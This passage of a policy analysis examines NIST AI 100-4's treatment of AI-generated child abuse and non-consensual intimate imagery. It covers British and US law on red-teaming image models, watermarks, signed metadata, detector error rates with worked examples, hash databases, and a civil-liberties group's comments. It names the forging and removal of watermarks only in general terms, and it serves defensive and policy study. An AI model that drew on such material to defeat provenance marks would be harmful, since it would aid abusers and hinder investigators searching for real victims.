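Britain has gone further than the United States towards allowing tests on models themselves. In November 2025, Lord Hanson announced a proposed legal defence for testing AI models for CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). A minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they ran such tests (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

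The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the Secretary of State may permit relevant organisations to possess generators of child abuse images for purposes such as testing. A developer therefore cannot rely on the defence until ministers use that power. The law firm DWF notes in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only some provisions of the Act took effect on 29 June.

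Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that US federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test models for CSAM. Two Senate bills would give NIST more work on the subject, but neither had become law as of the latest available records.

The first bill, which Senator John Cornyn introduced in July 2025, would have NIST write a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training datasets, and would give developers who follow it some immunity from civil suits. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) records no progress after the day of introduction. The bill would fill a gap in the Profile, but civil immunity would not protect a red-teamer from prosecution for producing an illegal image.

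Senator Mark Warner's bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates synthetic CSAM or NCII, and would require NIST to develop benchmarks and tests, according to PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). FastDemocracy's page of the same title (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 21 July 2026. NIST would then face the difficulty it described in 2024. Kale and colleagues say US law allows only law enforcement to generate CSAM, so NIST would probably have to test with stand-ins or work with the police.

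## Can provenance, detection and hashing limit the harm once an image exists?

Filters and tests before release will miss some abusive images, and people who run a free model on their own computer can avoid these safeguards altogether. NIST AI 100-4 therefore covers techniques for images that already exist. Provenance data records where an image came from, and synthetic content detection estimates whether AI made or altered it. Hashing recognises an image that someone has already reported, so it most directly helps platforms stop copies from spreading. NIST cautioned in 2024 that researchers had not yet fully examined how well many provenance and detection techniques work.

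### Watermarks and signed metadata

A digital watermark is information placed in the content itself, which for a picture means its pixels. Overt watermarks, such as the logo across a stock photograph, are visible. Covert ones are changes too slight for people to notice, and only a matching detector can read them. A simple covert method overwrites the last binary digit of the colour values of certain pixels. Developers can also add the mark during generation. Many image generators refine random noise step by step into a picture, so a developer can plant a pattern in the noise and look for traces of it later.

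A watermark can hold only a limited amount of data. Some watermarks signal only that they are present, while others carry information such as the name of the model. Repeating the data across the image helps the watermark survive edits but uses up space, and altering the image more strongly lowers its quality. If developers keep their detectors private, someone with an image of unknown origin has to check with each developer in turn. Publishing the detectors makes checking easier but also makes watermarks easier to forge.

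Metadata is information attached to a file, such as its creation date and the tool used to make it. Anyone with a copy of the file can alter ordinary metadata, but a digital signature makes such changes detectable. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the image and its metadata. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code came from that signer and that neither the image nor the metadata has changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a free specification for signing files this way.

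A valid signature shows only that the signer vouched for the metadata, not that the metadata is true. For example, a camera could sign a photograph that its own built-in AI had altered. Many platforms also remove metadata from uploads, partly to protect users' privacy, so it may not reach the viewer. NIST suggests using signed metadata and watermarks together, so that the watermark remains if the metadata is lost.

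### What a mark can do for a victim

According to NIST, people who want to make abusive sexual images may avoid a tool that marks its output. A mark could help a woman prove that a nude picture of her is fake. It could also help investigators separate synthetic images from authentic ones, which presumably show real victims, and identify which tools people misuse. NIST expects these benefits mostly when the offender is unsophisticated and does not look for a tool that leaves no mark.

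Deterrence may therefore only move abuse elsewhere. Many offenders already use freely available models, which they can run without marking the output. NIST was more hopeful in its April 2024 draft, where it suggested that robust watermarks and signed metadata could hinder people who make and sell this material. In the final text, NIST concludes that it will be hard to use provenance techniques to add barriers that offenders cannot remove fairly easily, unless the mark can be built irreversibly into the model.

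Proving that an image is fake also leaves much of the harm in place. NIST acknowledges that victims experience humiliation and degradation whether or not the image is labeled, and that there is little evidence on whether labels reduce the harm. A covert mark informs viewers only after a platform turns it into a visible notice. Labels may matter most to someone whose employer or a court believes the picture is real, but classmates who pass around a fake nude may already know that it is fake.

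A false mark could do worse damage. In the final text, NIST warns that an abuser could label real CSAM as AI-generated to make an investigation less likely or the child harder to identify. The draft's section on provenance and sexual imagery lacked this warning. Researchers had already shown they could forge many kinds of image watermark, so an "AI-generated" mark seems too weak a reason for investigators to stop looking for a child.

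According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), watermarks survive recompression, format conversion and the loss of metadata, but determined attackers can weaken them. Because the watermark is in the pixels and the metadata is stored separately in the file, the two can contradict each other, and an investigator would then have to decide which to believe.

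NIST had suggested that watermarks added during generation might be more secure than those added afterwards, although researchers had removed some of the former too. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, reports that nobody had comprehensively studied the robustness of watermarks embedded in the initial noise. *WARP* (2026) describes earlier robustness tests as fragmented and introduces a common test covering 32 watermarking methods and 34 kinds of attack. For now, watermarks seem more likely to survive ordinary online sharing than deliberate attempts to remove them.

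### Detecting synthetic images

If an image has no mark, a detector can look for traces of how it was made. These include visible signs, such as shadows that do not match the lighting, and statistical ones, such as an unusual balance of fine and coarse detail or the absence of the noise pattern a camera sensor leaves. Detectors usually score how likely an image is to be synthetic, and the user chooses the cutoff for flagging it. People can help with hard cases, but NIST cites a 2024 study in which human judgements of synthetic images, video and audio were close to chance.

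Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would not identify abuse. It would flag an AI-generated landscape and pass a real private photograph that a former partner had posted without consent. For CSAM, knowing whether an image is AI-generated often does not affect whether a platform should remove it, since realistic synthetic CSAM is illegal too. Detection matters more to investigators searching for real victims.

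Detectors also make mistakes, and their effect depends on how common synthetic images are. NIST asks, without answering, whether it would be enough for a detector to catch 80 per cent of synthetic images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of authentic ones. Suppose that a platform runs this detector on 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 are synthetic. It catches 8,000 of those and misses 2,000. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 990,000 authentic images, which is 9,900. The share of flags that are right is

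8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 9,900) ≈ 45 per cent.

More than half of the flagged images are therefore authentic. If half of the million images were synthetic, about 99 per cent of the flags would be right, because there would be far more synthetic images to catch. But the detector would still label 5,000 authentic photographs as synthetic. If police used it to decide which images to set aside, they might set aside photographs of real children. NIST reports that some researchers prefer to fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01 per cent, and measure how many synthetic images the detector catches. For CSAM and NCII investigations, NIST recommends combining several methods.

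### Newer generators

Detectors tend to work best on images from the generators they were trained on. In two studies that NIST cites, from 2022 and 2023, detectors tested on images from other generators were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 detectors, as released, on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most did little better than guessing, and many labelled almost every image real. AIDE, for example, correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the real images but only 0.1 per cent of the generated ones. Retraining on a small share of the new images raised AIDE's accuracy to 87.1 per cent, and the paper's own new detector reached 88.5 per cent. However, their training images came from the same 26 generators as the test images, so these results show how well a detector can do when its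 developer has samples from each generator.

Newer detectors may work better on images from generators they were not trained on. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces a detector called FOX, which scored 93.4 on images from 14 generators released after December 2024. The score is the percentage chance that FOX rates a random synthetic image as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one. This is a good result, but a platform cannot tell from it how many authentic photographs FOX would wrongly flag at a given cutoff.

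In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 systems on images that people had shared online, of which 600 were generated or edited by AI and 638 were real photographs. The best system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.57 per cent of the photographs. Both figures are somewhat worse than those in NIST's illustration. The ten dedicated visual detectors caught only 28 per cent of the AI images on average.

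The table applies these error rates to the same million images.

| Detector | Synthetic images caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's illustration | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested by Yu and colleagues | 6,000 | about 15,500 | 28% |
| New detector by Ding and colleagues | 8,730 | about 102,000 | 8% |

The last row shows that an accuracy of 88.5 per cent is, on its own, a poor guide to how well a detector would work in practice. The detector wrongly flagged about a tenth of the real images, which would mean a very large number of false alarms where almost all images are real. A stricter cutoff would reduce these false alarms, but the detector would also catch fewer fakes.

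Sexual imagery might be even harder to detect. Neither benchmark focuses on it, and the largest category in the one by Yu and colleagues is public affairs and conflict. General-purpose models can use information about public events. For example, one flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the fire. No such public record exists for a nude of a private person. Yu and colleagues also found that most detectors missed small edits to real photographs. An undressing app changes more of the picture, but it may also leave the original face and room intact.

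### Recognising images already reported

Hashing does not depend on how someone made an image. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image is CSAM or NCII, an organisation can compute its hash and put it in a shared database. Platforms then compare the hashes of new uploads with those in the database.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it recognises only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays roughly the same when the picture still looks the same to a person, for example after compression or a change in brightness. A platform can use perceptual hashes to find altered copies, but they can wrongly match two unrelated pictures or fail to match two similar ones.

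The main US database for CSAM belongs to the hotline NCMEC, which by 2024 had begun adding AI-generated images that people reported to it. For NCII, NIST gives StopNCII.org as an example of a service where victims themselves tag the images. This solves part of the consent problem, since the person in the picture knows whether she agreed to it. But she has to do the work, and she can do it only if she knows the image exists. NIST's list of research needs includes ways to relieve victims of this burden and to notify them.

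Even a hash database as large as the ones LAION used cannot keep up with a generator that produces a new picture in seconds, and it helps only on services that check it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms a reason to use hashing because it requires them to look for identical copies.

Someone also has to decide which images go on the hash list. Reviewers may disagree about whether a pose is sexually explicit, or whether a synthetic picture shows a person of 16 or 20. A woman may have consented to the making of an image but not to its distribution. A hash match shows only that an image is on the list, without recording these doubts or the limits of consent. NIST says that accurate labelling still requires human reviewers, and that the work harms their mental health.

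A leaked hash database could expose the victims it was meant to protect, because researchers have built AI models that reconstruct images from some perceptual hashes. NIST asks for more research on perceptual hashing that preserves privacy.

The final text nevertheless says that hashing "will prevent all harms" of AI-generated CSAM and NCII, which is almost certainly a misprint. The sentence continues "but it could reduce the impact and severity of these harms", which makes sense only if the first half is negative. The April 2024 draft said that hashing "may not prevent the harms", so the final version was probably meant to read "will not prevent all harms". The draft also describes these images as harmful from the moment of their creation, before anyone could have hashed them.

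### What the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a US nonprofit that works on civil liberties in digital technology. CDT's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (31 May 2024) praises the draft as thorough but asks for changes to the chapter on sexual imagery and to the report as a whole.

CDT's main concern was that NIST discussed CSAM and NCII together in the chapter. Removing every suspected image may be reasonable for CSAM, but filtering images of adults by guessing whether they consented could suppress lawful art, medical information and sexual images that adults made willingly. CDT also wanted NIST to examine how existing hash databases work in practice, and named StopNCII and Take It Down, an NCMEC service that shares its name with the later Act.

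| CDT's request | NIST's final text |
|---|---|
| Treat CSAM and NCII separately | Keeps them together, but cautions that measures may not work equally well for all forms |
| Examine StopNCII and Take It Down | Names StopNCII as an example, does not mention Take It Down |
| Explore warning messages when a filter detects a suspect request | Describes warnings for people seeking CSAM as a growing area of research |
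| Explore asking users whether the person shown has consented | Not included |
| Say which companies should give independent researchers data | Not included |
| Set out a process for companies, researchers, civil society and users to work together | Calls for coordination, proposes no process |

The additions on StopNCII and warning messages match what CDT requested, though other commenters may have asked for them too. Most of the requests that NIST left out would have required it to say who should do what, a larger step than adding an example to a survey of techniques.

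The question about consent is an exception, because it is a technical measure that a developer could add to an image editor. It would come before the image existed, unlike a watermark or a hash. CDT conceded that users could easily lie and that more research was needed, but thought that having to answer might lead some of them to stop.
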